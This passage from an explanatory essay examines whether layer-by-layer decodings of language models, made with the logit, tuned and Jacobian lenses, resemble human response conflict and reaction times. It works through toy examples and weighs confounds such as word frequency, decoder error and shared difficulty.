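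The time to decision has a different weakness, because it equals $L$ both when the right answer takes the lead only in the last layer and when it never does. Suppose a 40-layer model settles on the right answer at layer 20 for every item without a competitor. With a competitor, it does the same for 80 per cent of the items and gets the other 20 per cent wrong. The wrong items count as 40, so the mean rises from 20 to 24 layers. This looks like a delay, even though the model still settled at layer 20 on every item it got right.

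### Which models show the pattern

The averages over all models were mostly consistent with competitor interference, with both measures generally higher for the competitor items. The exceptions were the change-of-mind scores for gender bias and syllogisms.

Hu and colleagues use the recall of capital cities to show how models differ. On items with a salient competitor, OLMo-2 13B, a 40-layer model, favoured the intuitive city in its intermediate layers and the capital in later ones. GPT-2 favoured the intuitive city throughout, and Llama 3.1 405B favoured the capital throughout. On items without a salient competitor, all three models favoured the capital throughout.

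Of these three models, only the mid-sized one showed the crossing. The small one was wrong from start to finish, and the largest showed no sign of a wrong answer in the lead. Across all the models, mid-sized ones tended to have the highest change-of-mind scores with or without a salient competitor, so competition from an intuitive answer cannot fully explain their high scores.

The largest models reached their decisions earliest in both conditions, and the gap between the conditions shrank as models grew. Competition may delay larger models less, but the gap could also shrink because they make fewer mistakes. Wrong answers are assigned the maximum time to decision, so getting more of the competitor items right would shrink the gap even if the timing of right answers stayed the same.

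As in mouse tracking, a curve averaged over many questions can also show a change of lead that happens on none of them. Suppose the right answer's lead rises across the layers from −4 to −1 on 21 questions and from +1 to +4 on another 21. The average rises from −1.5 to +1.5, yet the same answer stays ahead throughout on every question. The mean change-of-mind score is 1.5, all of it from questions that the model gets wrong. A stronger test would count the questions on which the wrong answer leads for several layers before the right one wins.

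Another reason for caution is that answers can settle late even without a tempting alternative. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) compares the distribution decoded at each layer of GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's 36-layer open model, with the one at the last layer. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. In one worked solution, the distributions for words such as "and" and "is" came close to their final form in fairly early layers, while those for numbers after an equals sign, as in 8 + 5 = 13, settled only in later layers. The sum 8 + 5 doesn't seem to have a familiar wrong answer, so the late settling more likely comes from the calculation itself.

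### Whether the wrong answer is just a common word

Chicago could also lead in the early layers because it is a common name. Before a model has processed what a prompt is about, its top prediction is whatever tends to come next in text generally. People write about large cities more than small ones, so the intuitive wrong answer to a question about capitals will often also be the more common name.

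Gupta and colleagues measured such guessing by applying a tuned lens to Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. They sorted each model's vocabulary by frequency. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text. In Pythia-6.9B, one of these ten was the top prediction for more than 75 per cent of passages at the first layer and about 34 per cent at the final layer. Tokens outside the most common thousand were the top prediction for about 10 per cent of passages in early layers, and this share rose by around 300 per cent by the final layer. When one of these rarer tokens was the top prediction at the first layer, another token almost always replaced it later.

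The 75 per cent reflects a weaker bias towards common tokens than a system that knew only their frequencies would show. That system would always guess the most common token first, so its first guess would be among the ten most common tokens in 100 per cent of cases. Gupta and colleagues similarly argue that using corpus statistics is the best available strategy without context. On this view, an early guess of "the" comes from missing information rather than a conflict between answers.

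None of the ten commonest tokens is likely to be a city. Applying the finding to Chicago and Springfield therefore requires an extra step, namely that frequency also governs the order of two much rarer tokens. Bayes' rule shows what would follow if it did. With $c$ for the prompt, $S$ for Springfield and $C$ for Chicago,

$$\log\frac{p(S\mid c)}{p(C\mid c)} = \log\frac{p(S)}{p(C)} + \log\frac{p(c\mid S)}{p(c\mid C)} .$$

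The first term on the right compares how often the two names occur in general, and the second is the evidence from this prompt. If Chicago is ten times as frequent as the other name, the first term is about −2.3. Suppose the evidence from the prompt totals 0, 0.5, 1.0, 2.0, 3.1 and 3.9 after each of the toy model's six layers. The trajectory is then −2.3, −1.8, −1.3, −0.3, +0.8, +1.6.

The frequency trajectory has a time to decision of 5, the same as the trajectory in which the right answer overtakes, and a change-of-mind score of 2.3 instead of 2.0, so the two measures barely distinguish them. Yet in the frequency trajectory the prompt never favours Chicago, which leads only because it started ahead. Every layer that changes the balance shifts it towards Springfield.

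The distinction between a head start and a habit also applies to the Stroop model. Its reading habit comes from practice, but it practised both words equally, so it favours "green" only when it receives the word GREEN. A general preference for the name Chicago would be more like a network whose outputs start at unequal levels before any stimulus, or a person who is readier to respond with one hand before the letters appear.

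The shape of a trajectory partly indicates which explanation applies. A head start from frequency should be largest in the first layers and then shrink. If Chicago's lead grows in the middle layers, as it does from −0.2 to −2.0 in the first toy trajectory, something in the prompt has probably favoured Chicago. In OLMo-2 13B, the intuitive cities led in intermediate layers, where one would expect a model to retrieve places associated with Illinois. But if the decoder works poorly in the first layers, a small early lead may only mean that the decoder missed a larger one.

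Llama 3.1 405B is evidence that frequency isn't the whole explanation. It favoured the capitals throughout, even though the intuitive cities were presumably also named more often in its training text. Perhaps such a large model processes the prompt within a few layers, or the lens produces little usable output before then.

Other results suggest that frequency matters more. On the items without a salient competitor, even GPT-2 favoured the right capital from the early layers on. Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that models store facts in their middle layers, so recalling the fact is unlikely to explain such an early lead. Frequency would explain it if the capitals in these items are also the better-known cities, with names that appear more often. The animal items have the same problem. "Fish" is a more common word than "mammal", which would give an early advantage to the wrong answer for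 the whale, and to the right answer for the salmon when the alternative is "mammal".

The gender items largely avoid the problem. "Man" and "woman" are each the right answer in some items and the wrong one in others, depending on whether the prompt mentions a grandfather or a grandmother. The syllogisms also use only two answers, "valid" and "invalid". If the items balance the two words across conditions, a more common word can't favour the competitor condition. The change-of-mind score failed to show the expected difference in these two domains, as would happen if frequency produced much of the effect for capitals and animals.

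The exceptions have other possible explanations. In the capitals and animal items, the model has learned both the right answer and the tempting one from its training text. In the gender items and syllogisms, it has to work out the right answer from the prompt, so the two answers may become readable in a different order. A general default towards one answer could also hide an effect. Gupta and colleagues found that Pythia-6.9B kept switching its top choice on multiple-choice questions and leaned somewhat towards option A in the middle layers. A similar default towards "valid" would produce positive scores for every item whose right answer is "invalid", with or without a conflicting belief, and the added variation would make a real difference between the conditions harder to detect.

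Neither set of results separates frequency from competition. The conditions in the capitals experiment may differ in both, and the frequency analysis used ordinary text, with no pairs of competing answers. One way to separate them is to measure the same two names after a neutral prompt such as "She had never been to". If $D_{20}$ is −2.0 after the question about the capital and −1.8 after the neutral prompt, only 0.2 of Chicago's 2.0 lead is specific to the question. Another way is to choose competitors whose first tokens are no more frequent than those of the capitals, since the log-odds compare first tokens. If a tokeniser splits Springfield into "Spring" and "field", the relevant frequency is that of "Spring", which includes mentions of the season.

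### What the logit lens misreads

Everything so far assumes that the lens gives a usable value at each layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of research on the internal mechanisms of AI models, that intermediate states may have a very different format from the one the output step expects.

A mismatch of format can even create a crossing. Suppose that from the first layer on, the state contains a signal of constant strength 4 that later leads the model to answer Springfield. The logit lens measures only the part of it that points in the direction of Springfield's output row minus Chicago's. With $\theta$ for the angle between the signal and this direction, and ignoring normalisation, the lens gives

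$$D_\ell = 4\cos\theta_\ell .$$

The value is −2 at an angle of 120 degrees, so Chicago seems to lead. It rises to 0 at 90 degrees and 4 at 0 degrees. If the layers gradually rotate the signal into line with the output matrix, the trajectory crosses from Chicago to Springfield although the information in the state never changed. The change-of-mind score is then 2 even though there was no competition between the answers.

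Real models seem to carry information that the logit lens cannot decode. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, built a language model from units with limited outputs, which makes it easier to tell what each unit detects. In the middle of the network, the logit lens could not decode what the units wrote into the residual stream. After a correction for each layer, the computation behind a completion became visible several layers earlier. A time to decision measured with the logit lens could therefore be several layers too late.

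Oskin also separates detecting a concept from naming it. Most of the feed-forward inputs he examined responded selectively to something, but only about half decoded to a category of words. Abstract concepts matched no token in the middle of the network and became decodable only in the final layers. A model like this might have identified the capital well before the word could be decoded with any lens. His model is unusual by design, though he thinks ordinary transformers plausibly have a similar structure. He also cites work on function vectors, which can steer a model but do not decode into tokens.

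Lens errors affect the two measures differently. The change-of-mind score is the lowest value from any layer, including the early ones, where the decoder is least reliable. The time to decision depends only on the last layer in which the wrong answer leads. Nonsense values in the first few layers can't change this time if the correct answer actually overtakes the wrong one later, but a signal that rotates slowly through the middle layers can delay the measured crossing.

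### What the tuned lens may skip

The correction that the tuned lens learns for each layer consists of a matrix $A_\ell$, which multiplies the state, and a vector $b_\ell$, which is then added. The usual output step follows:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

In the largest GPT-2, each state contains 1,600 numbers, so $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ together have about 2.6 million adjustable values per layer. Training sets these values to minimize the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between $p_\ell$ and the model's final distribution. This divergence is zero when the two distributions match.

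In the example with the rotated signal, the matrix could learn to turn the signal back, and the false lead for Chicago would disappear. But the matrix is trained to match the final answer, not what the layer is computing. Suppose the state at layer 20 represents "Illinois" and "capital", but the model has not yet retrieved Springfield. If such states usually lead to the name of a state capital, the matrix can raise the scores of those names before the model itself does. Barez and colleagues point to evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does.

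Even if the tuned lens shows the right answer ahead from an early layer, the model may still have favored a wrong answer along the way. A wrong answer that leads under the tuned lens is stronger evidence, because the lens is trained to match the model's final output and so tends to hide earlier wrong answers.

That argument does not hold for common words. If an early state contained no information about the next token, the tuned lens could do no better than give the same distribution every time. The distribution with the smallest average divergence from the model's final distributions is their average, which ranks common tokens highest. The lens would then produce common tokens through $b_\ell$, even though the early state did not encode them. Gupta and colleagues report extra checks on the lens and conclude that their results represent information in the early layers. The same checks are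 needed when a frequently mentioned city leads in the early layers.

The tuned lens agrees with one test that doesn't depend on decoding. For multiple-choice questions, Gupta and colleagues identified the earliest layer at which the lens ranked A, B, C and D as the top four tokens. On average, this was close to the layer at which their activation patching began to change the answer to "positive" or "negative". So the lens located a change that affected what the model did. The agreement concerns which set of answers is available, and doesn't show that the lens orders two answers within the set correctly.

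Hu and colleagues used the logit lens for their main results and found similar results when they repeated part of the work with the tuned lens, for the models that had one available. The comparison they show is of how well measures from each lens predict human behaviour. Two lenses could predict it equally well and still differ on the layer at which the right answer overtakes the wrong one.

### A lens based on later effects

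In 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a third decoder, the Jacobian lens. Barez and colleagues describe it as a way to find out how an intermediate state influences later outputs. Imagine changing one number in the state at layer 20 by a tiny amount and recording how every number in the final state changes. Doing this for each number in turn gives a table of sensitivities, which mathematicians call a Jacobian matrix. The lens averages these matrices over many prompts and over pairs of positions, where the final state may be at the same position as the change or a later one:

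$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}^{t'}}{\partial h_\ell^{t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t .$$

The method then multiplies the state by $J_\ell$ before the usual output step. If $J_\ell$ left every state unchanged, the result would be the logit lens. The matrix comes from the behaviour of the model's later layers and is not trained to match the model's final answers, whereas the tuned lens is.

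This suits the Stroop analogy better because it ties a decoded token to an effect on the output. But the effect is an average over other prompts, so a direction that usually promotes Chicago may do nothing after the question about the capital of Illinois. The matrix also covers later positions, so log-odds from this lens do not measure competition for the next token alone. A high score for Chicago might mean that the model will mention it later, as in "Springfield, not Chicago".

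The lens also works only over a limited range of layers. Barez and colleagues give the useful range for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as roughly 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the network. The decoded concepts are noisy before that range and move close to the model's output after it. In a 40-layer model with the same proportions, the range would run from about layer 15 to layer 37. That would cover many mid-layer leads but not the first layers, where frequency should matter most. The lens also decodes one token at a time, which is a problem for names made up of several tokens.

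Outside Anthropic, attempts to reproduce the method have had mixed results. In an informal test on GPT-2 small and medium, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's own next token in all 11 layers of the small model and 22 of 23 layers of the medium model. It also did worse on tokens up to five places ahead, where it should have had an advantage. Using more data to calculate the matrix did not help.

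That test used 60 prompts for the main comparison and at most 150 text sequences to calculate the matrix, while the original work used about a thousand sequences. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves less room for improvement. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports a successful replication of the core claims on a much larger model, Qwen 3.6 27B, so the failure on GPT-2 could be due to its size. Until someone tests the lens on models between these two sizes, its trajectories are most trustworthy in models where a separate check has shown that it works.

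Using all three lenses on the same questions would be more informative than choosing one. Their errors differ, so if Chicago leads under all three, the lead is less likely to come from the decoder.

### When an instruction overrides the familiar answer

In the Stroop task, the instruction determines which of two available answers is right. But the answer to the question about the capital of Illinois is Springfield under any instruction, and a model that outputs "Chicago" may just not have learned that fact.

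A closer test would use an instruction that redefines or forbids a familiar answer. A prompt could say that the capital of France is Lyon for the rest of a game, and then ask for the capital. Paris is the prepotent answer, which the model has certainly learned. The experimenter can compare the trajectories for the same question with and without the rule, which keeps the frequency of the names the same. A second set of prompts could swap the roles by making Paris the answer to a question that normally calls for Lyon.

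Such prompts contain the new answer, so attention can copy it directly, perhaps in an early layer. When a prompt forbids an answer, as in "do not say Paris", attention can copy the forbidden word instead. An early lead for Paris might then come more from repetition than from habit. A control prompt that mentions Paris without forbidding it would help to measure the effect of repetition.

Of the five domains Hu and colleagues tested, the gender items most resemble the Stroop task, because a stereotype favours one word while the prompt makes the other correct. The syllogism items also resemble it because the prompt instructs the model to assume that the first two sentences are true, regardless of what it has learned about the world. The change-of-mind score did not show the expected effect in these two domains, so the evidence for an early wrong lead is weakest in the tasks most like the Stroop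 task. Time to decision was still generally higher when there was a competing answer, but mistakes also raise that measure, so the result needs checking on correct answers alone.

### Models that outsiders can't decode

All 18 language models in the experiment have public weights and came out between 2019 and early 2025. A layer trajectory requires the state after every layer, which companies do not normally provide for closed models, so outside researchers can't run the capitals test on the most capable systems. The range of useful layers for Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that a developer can decode such a model, but it only shows where concepts are readable, not which of two answers leads.

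Results from the open models could overstate or understate how common the pattern is in other models. Llama 3.1 405B had no crossing on the capitals, which suggests that stronger models may show the pattern less on easy facts. They might still show it on harder questions, where the right answer is harder to work out but the tempting wrong one is still easy to retrieve. Most systems that the public uses have also been trained further as assistants, unlike the base models in the experiment.

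## Comparisons of layer measures with human response times

If a late crossing in a language model resembles the conflict that slows people down, people should respond more slowly to questions with late crossings. Researchers have tested predictions of this kind by calculating measures from a model's layers and comparing them with human response times. The measures often predict the times, but this might be only because the same questions are hard for both models and people.

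### Five sets of human data

In their second experiment, Hu and colleagues compared the 18 language models with people on the animal, syllogism and two capitals tasks, and compared vision transformers with people on images. They left out the gender items, which resemble the Stroop task most.

| Task | People | What they did | Measures besides accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, recall | 56 | typed the capital | response time, three typing measures |
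| Capitals, recognition | 41 | pressed one of two keys | response time |
| Animal categories | 108 | moved a mouse to one of two categories | response time, four measures of the path |
| Syllogisms | about 13 responses per item | judged arguments valid or invalid | response time |
| Images | 4 to 10 per image set | chose among 16 categories | response time |

Hu and colleagues collected the capitals data online and took the rest from earlier experiments by other groups. The animal task was originally in German, so the models read English translations. The images came in 17 sets of unusual or degraded pictures of everyday objects.

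In the recall task, response time runs from when the question appears to when the answer is submitted, so it includes typing. "Springfield" takes longer to type than "Salem", even if both come to mind equally quickly. The time of the first keypress after the answer box was last empty is a better measure of thinking time, but because of a technical problem it is available for only 30 of the 56 participants. The researchers also counted backspaces, which can show that someone changed their answer, as when they type "Chic", delete it and type "Springfield". But backspaces can also come from correcting a spelling mistake.

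### Turning layers into predictors

The change-of-mind score and the time to decision are two of 14 layer measures in the experiment. Most of the others are based on four quantities that the logit lens gives at every layer: the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens, and the correct answer's rank, log-probability and log-odds over the competitor. Hu and colleagues summed each quantity over all layers and found the layer where it changed most.

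They summed positive and negative log-odds separately. The negative values in the toy trajectory −0.2, −1.5, −2.0, −0.5, +0.8, +1.6 add up to 4.2 in magnitude, while those in +0.2, −2.0, +0.3, +0.7, +1.2, +1.6 add up to 2.0. The change-of-mind score is 2.0 for both, so the sum better separates a lasting lead from a dip in a single layer.

The remaining three measures concern "boosting". The researchers decoded what each layer adds to the residual stream. The layer's score is, in effect, the rise in the right answer's logit minus the rise in the competitor's, times √2, with a fall in either logit counted as zero. A layer that adds 3 to Springfield's logit and 1 to Chicago's scores about 2.8. A layer that leaves Springfield's logit unchanged and subtracts 2 from Chicago's scores zero, although it shifts the log-odds by the same amount. The measure therefore doesn't count suppression of the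 competitor, which is how the settling models of the Stroop and flanker tasks resolve conflict.

The final output alone might predict human times, since a small final margin would take longer to reach a threshold. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites research on logical reasoning in which language models had a larger gap between their top two answers on items that people answered faster. Hu and colleagues therefore tested whether a layer measure adds anything to the final layer's values. Their regression for the response of person $p$ to item $i$ has the form

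$$y_{pi} = \beta\, m_i + g_i + u_p + \varepsilon_{pi} .$$

Here $m_i$ is the layer measure, $u_p$ accounts for some people being faster than others, and $\varepsilon_{pi}$ is noise. The baseline $g_i$ contains the final layer's entropy, rank, log-probability and log-odds, and every product of two or more of them, for 15 terms in total. For response times and the other measures of processing, the regression uses only trials that people answered correctly.

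The researchers fitted the equation with and without $\beta\, m_i$ and calculated a Bayes factor, the ratio of the data's probability under the two versions. A Bayes factor of 3 means the data are three times as probable with the layer measure as without it.

### Where the layer measures helped

For many combinations of model, task and measure, the Bayes factor favoured including the layer measure. This was true of the change-of-mind score, the time to decision and the broader set of measures, including when the baseline came from the middle layer instead of the last. On the text tasks, measures of confidence in the right answer explained more of the variation in human accuracy, while entropy measures explained more of the variation in response times and other signs of effort. On images, entropy predicted accuracy better than response times.

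Hu and colleagues also calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation between items in average human behaviour that a single measure explains. It was often substantial for the two interference measures, but near zero for many combinations of layer measure, human measure and model. The researchers don't regard the low values as a problem, because they had no reason to expect every measure from every model to predict every human variable. The text tasks gave about 4,000 combinations (14 layer measures, 16 human measures and 18 models), so some high values would also have occurred by chance.

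Larger models predicted human accuracy and response times better for capitals recognition and syllogisms, but worse for animals. For capitals recall, the gains from size levelled off. Mid-sized models showed the strongest change-of-mind effects but did not consistently predict the human data best, as they should have if those effects were the main source of the predictions.

An earlier version of the paper, *Linking forward-pass dynamics in Transformers and real-time human processing*, gives more detail on three models from Meta's Llama 2 family. On the animal task, layer measures from the 7-billion-parameter model improved the prediction of human response times and of the moment when the mouse accelerated most, even though the model's own trajectories showed little competition from the intuitive but wrong category.

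On the syllogisms, the same model's summed log-probability of the right answer improved the prediction of human accuracy (p = 0.004) and of response times when logic and belief conflicted (p = 0.04). No measure from the 13-billion-parameter model improved either prediction, and those from the 70-billion-parameter model improved only the prediction of response times. All three models performed at about chance on these arguments, so their trajectories could hardly show a correct answer emerging reliably.

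For images, the researchers ran a separate test on each of the 17 sets. Summed entropy from the larger of two vision transformers improved the prediction of human accuracy in 94 per cent of the tests and of response times in 71 per cent. For the smaller transformer, the summed reciprocal rank of the correct category improved the prediction of response times in every test. The images had no designated competing answer, so these results concern general difficulty rather than interference.

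### One slow city counted fifty times

The regressions for capitals and animals have a term for each person but none for each item, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If people are slow to name a capital because its name is hard to spell, the regression will count dozens of slow responses as independent evidence for whatever layer measure happens to be high for that capital.

A standard approximation shows how much this can matter. If a predictor explains a share $R^2$ of the variance in $n$ data points, the Bayes factor in its favour is roughly

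$$\mathrm{BF} \approx \frac{(1-R^2)^{-n/2}}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

Suppose that 42 capitals have 50 correct answers each, and that stable differences between capitals account for 10 per cent of the variance in response times. About one time in nine, a measure unrelated to response times will by chance have a correlation of at least 0.25, positive or negative, with those differences. A correlation of 0.25 explains 0.6 per cent of the variance in the 2,100 individual responses and gives a Bayes factor of about 16, which looks like strong evidence for the measure. If the analysis instead treats each capital as one data point, the same correlation gives a Bayes factor of 0.6, which is slight evidence against the measure.

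The animal data are also limited because they cover only 19 animals. The baseline's 15 terms and its constant can fit 16 of the 19 average times exactly, so only three independent differences between animals remain for a layer measure to explain. An arbitrary measure would explain, on average, a third of the remaining variation. With more than a hundred participants, even this accidental fit could produce a high Bayes factor.

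The syllogism regressions, which gave the mixed results for the three Llama models, include a term for items, but the data don't identify individual participants. Reanalyzing the capitals data with terms for both people and items would show how much of the evidence remains.

### The missing control for capitals

The models completed 42 capitals items with a salient competitor and 20 without, but people saw only the 42 with a competitor, so the experiment did not measure human interference for capitals. Measuring it would require comparing response times for Illinois with those for an equally familiar state that has no tempting wrong capital. That state would serve as the baseline, as the row of Xs does in the Stroop task.

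Without that comparison, the correlation across the 42 items could come from anything that makes some items slower than others. Even if Chicago didn't slow anyone down as a competing answer, people may take longer over a capital they rarely hear about, and a model may decode it late because its training text rarely mentions it.

The animals and syllogisms are better in this respect, because people saw items with and without a conflict. But the regressions contain no term for conflict, so they test whether a layer measure predicts which items are slow, not whether conflict raises both that measure and human response times. Testing the effect of conflict for capitals would require the same people to answer the 20 other items too, ideally with each one matched to a competitor item for familiarity and answer length.

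### Early layers for gaze, late layers for choices

Kuribayashi and colleagues found a different link between a model's layers and human response times, in ordinary reading. They used surprisal, the negative log-probability of a word given the words before it. People tend to spend longer on words with high surprisal. Earlier research, which used only the final layer, had found that surprisal from large language models fits reading times worse than surprisal from small ones, which suggested that large models are less like people.

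They used the logit lens to decode surprisal at every layer of 21 models with 6 to 64 layers, and repeated the analysis with the tuned lens for 14 of them. For each layer, they tested how much a word's surprisal improved the prediction of human data beyond the word's length and frequency and the length, frequency and surprisal of the two preceding words. Intermediate layers of the larger models predicted the data at least as well as small models did.

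The best layers also depended on the human measure. Gaze duration is the time the eyes stay on a word when first reading it, typically around 200 ms. In self-paced reading, people press a button to see each new word. In the Maze task, they choose which of two words continues the sentence. The N400 is a brain potential that peaks about 400 ms after a word appears. The table gives the improvement in fit for each fifth of the network's depth, with layers decoded using the logit lens. Values are comparable only within a row.

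| Texts | Human measure | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories | self-paced reading | 23.6 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
| Natural Stories | Maze | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 31.8 |
| UCL corpus | gaze duration | 22.6 | 26.2 | 25.1 | 15.6 | 5.0 |
| UCL corpus | N400 | 57.5 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 12.9 | 32.3 |
| Short test sentences | gaze duration | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 12.0 |

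The Natural Stories rows are the most convincing because people read the same texts in both tasks. Early layers fit the button presses best and late layers fit the Maze choices best, and differences between the texts can't explain this contrast.

The UCL corpus is an exception. With the logit lens, the first fifth of the network fits the N400 best, even though the N400 is one of the slower measures. With the tuned lens, the pattern reverses, and the fit rises from 11.3 in the first fifth to 37.1 in the last. The layers that best match a measure can therefore depend on the decoder. In the short test sentences, the last fifth fits gaze duration best with both lenses, even though gaze duration is a fast measure.

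Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that early layers correspond to fast, shallow processes and later layers to slower, richer ones. But the human measures also differ in the information they depend on. Gaze duration may depend mostly on the word and its neighbours, while the Maze task, in which readers choose between two continuations, requires them to use the whole sentence. Early layers might match gaze duration because they have used little of the context, and late layers might match the Maze task because they have used more. A slow response that depended only on how common a word is could separate the two explanations, since late layers should fit it best if duration matters and early layers if information does.

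The Maze task is also the closest of the four to the Stroop task, because people choose between two answers. Its response times fit best with layers near the output, as one would expect if the final distribution, rather than the path through the layers, determined how hard the choice is. Surprisal concerns one word at a time, so the results don't show a wrong word ranking first in earlier layers and then being overtaken.

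### A vision model's solution layer

The study that comes closest to directly matching layer depth with human response time uses images. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) gave people and a vision transformer called VGGT the same task. Each trial showed two pictures of one object from different angles and one picture of a different object, and the task was to find the odd one out. More than 300 people completed about 25,000 trials in total. VGGT had been trained to estimate depth and camera positions from several pictures of a scene, but not to do this task. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect), VGGT averaged 83.0 and people averaged 78.9, a difference that was not statistically significant.

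The researchers compared VGGT's internal representations of the pictures at each of 24 layers and took the picture least similar to the other two as the model's choice. The solution layer is the earliest layer from which this choice is correct and stays correct, much like the time to decision. Finding it doesn't require decoding the representations into words, so the doubts about the logit lens don't apply. Other ways of comparing the pictures might give different solution layers, though.

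Bonnen and colleagues grouped the trials into bins by solution layer and compared the average human response times. Solution layer and average response time had a correlation of 0.80. The averages ranged from 3,238 ms in the fastest bin to 4,240 ms in the slowest, and the best-fitting line rose by 31 ms per layer. The partial correlation, which measures the association that remains after removing what the model's confidence can predict, was 0.16.

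The drop from 0.80 to 0.16 does not by itself show that confidence explains most of the correlation, because the two figures use different data points. The correlation of 0.80 is based on 19 bins. The partial correlation of 0.16 must come from individual trials, since its p-value of about 3 in 10 billion implies around 1,500 data points.

Averaging the trials in a bin removes most of the variation that the solution layer doesn't predict. If the correlation over individual trials is $r$, the relationship is linear and each bin contains $n$ trials, the correlation between bins is about

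$$r_{\text{bin}} = \sqrt{\frac{n r^2}{1 - r^2 + n r^2}} .$$

With 1,500 trials in 19 bins, $n$ is about 79. A correlation of 0.16 across individual trials then becomes 0.82 across bins, almost the reported value, so averaging alone could explain the difference between the two figures. Determining how much confidence contributes would require the correlation across individual trials without controlling for confidence.

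The binned figure indicates that average response times rise fairly steadily with the solution layer. The other figure indicates that, with confidence held constant, the solution layer accounts for about 2.5 per cent of the variation between trials, so it is of little use for predicting how long people will take on a particular set of pictures.

The slope of 31 ms per layer happens to fall within the 20 to 50 ms that Liao and Poggio proposed for one step of their recurrent network, but it can't be used to convert layers into response time. All 24 layers together would cover about 700 ms, and responses in even the fastest bin took more than three seconds. Bonnen and colleagues point out that people solve this task with a series of eye movements, while VGGT processes whole images in a single pass. They add that the correspondence may come from shared demands, such as task difficulty, rather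 than a shared method.

### Counting reasoning tokens instead of layers

The length of a reasoning model's chain of thought is another possible measure of time. The chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that this kind of language model writes out before it answers. Each token requires its own forward pass, so a longer chain takes more computation and usually more time.

The number of reasoning tokens meets several conditions for a reaction time that the number of layers does not. Every pass uses the same weights, the model decides when to stop reasoning, and repeated runs of the same question can produce different numbers of tokens. If a question with a tempting wrong answer took more reasoning tokens than a matched neutral question, the increase would be interference in the sense of added time.

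De Varda and colleagues (2025) compared the length of these chains with human response times on seven kinds of task, including arithmetic, syllogisms and problems with an intuitive wrong answer. According to *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, the correlations with average human times ranged from 0.34 to 0.89, so chain length accounted for between 12 and 79 per cent of the variation, depending on the task. The same paper extends the comparison to dilemmas about which online content to remove, examining whether harder cases increase effort in both people and models. It warns that such correlations don't establish a connection between the methods people and models use.

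Human response times and model token counts might agree because of question length, since people need more time to read a long question and a model may write more when there is more to discuss. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) controlled for length in a task where people and models chose between possible explanations. Item length had a correlation of 0.67 with human response time, so length alone could explain 45 per cent of the variation. The researchers removed the effect of length from both the response times and the token counts before correlating them, and the correlation remained highly significant for the reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B. Including wrong answers made little difference, which suggests that the association doesn't depend on the model or the person answering correctly.

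Chain length may also reflect a model's writing style more than the work it needs to do. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) varied the reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much reasoning a user requests, for GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B. Across six tasks, the match between token counts and human response times was almost the same at all three settings. Token counts also followed finer differences in how hard people found arithmetic problems, including those due to problem format. Hu and Wang conclude that the match comes from training and not from the amount of reasoning the model does at the time.

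A threshold model would produce the same result, though. If evidence for an answer accumulates at rate $v_i$ on question $i$ and the threshold is $\theta$, the time is $\theta / v_i$. Doubling the threshold doubles the time for every question and leaves the correlation with human times unchanged. The stable correlation therefore can't show whether the setting works like a threshold. A better test would be whether the questions that gain the most accuracy from a higher setting are also those on which people gain the most from extra time.

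Even if token counts are a good measure of time, they measure a different process from the layer trajectory, which covers one forward pass where a chain of thought may contain hundreds. People take seconds or minutes to solve arithmetic and logic problems, while a conflicting word in the Stroop task slows their responses by about a tenth of a second. The finding that reasoning models generate more tokens on hard problems is therefore evidence about deliberate reasoning, and doesn't support treating the layers of a single pass as moments in time.

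### What shared difficulty can produce

Question difficulty can explain all these correlations without any similarity in how people and models develop their answers. Suppose difficulty correlates at 0.7 with human response time and at 0.6 with a layer measure, and nothing else connects the two measures. Their correlation with each other is then 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

Controlling for the model's confidence or its final output reduces this figure but need not bring it to zero, because neither is a perfect measure of difficulty. If the control variable has a correlation of 0.8 with difficulty, its correlations with the human times and the layer measure are 0.56 and 0.48. The partial correlation is

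$$\frac{0.42 - 0.56 \times 0.48}{\sqrt{(1-0.56^2)(1-0.48^2)}} \approx 0.21 .$$

So a partial correlation like the 0.16 for VGGT could arise even if difficulty were the only link between the layer measure and response times. The same applies to the regressions for capitals, where a sum over 40 layers can add information beyond the final layer just because it is a second, less noisy indication of how hard the question is.

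In the earlier version of their paper, Hu and colleagues describe their results as predicting human measures but not yet explaining them. Before testing anyone, a researcher could still use a predictive layer measure to identify questions that people are likely to find hard, whether or not layers correspond to time.

### Tests that difficulty alone would not pass

A more demanding comparison would use how a human response develops over time instead of its end. In the recognition version of the capitals task, an experimenter could show people Illinois with the two cities and require an answer after 300, 500, 800 or 1,200 ms. Participants would first have to show, without time pressure, that they know the capital. Otherwise, someone who believes the capital is Chicago would look like someone in conflict.

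If people initially lean towards Chicago, their accuracy should start near 50 per cent, because the earliest answers are guesses, then fall below 50 before rising, as Gratton and colleagues found with flankers. If the question is merely hard, accuracy should rise slowly from 50 per cent, so difficulty shared by people and the model predicts which questions people answer slowly but not a dip in accuracy. The comparable measure for the model is the share of questions on which each layer favours the right city. Researchers could use half of the questions to match layers to deadlines, then test whether the same matching predicts the timing and depth of the dip on the other half.

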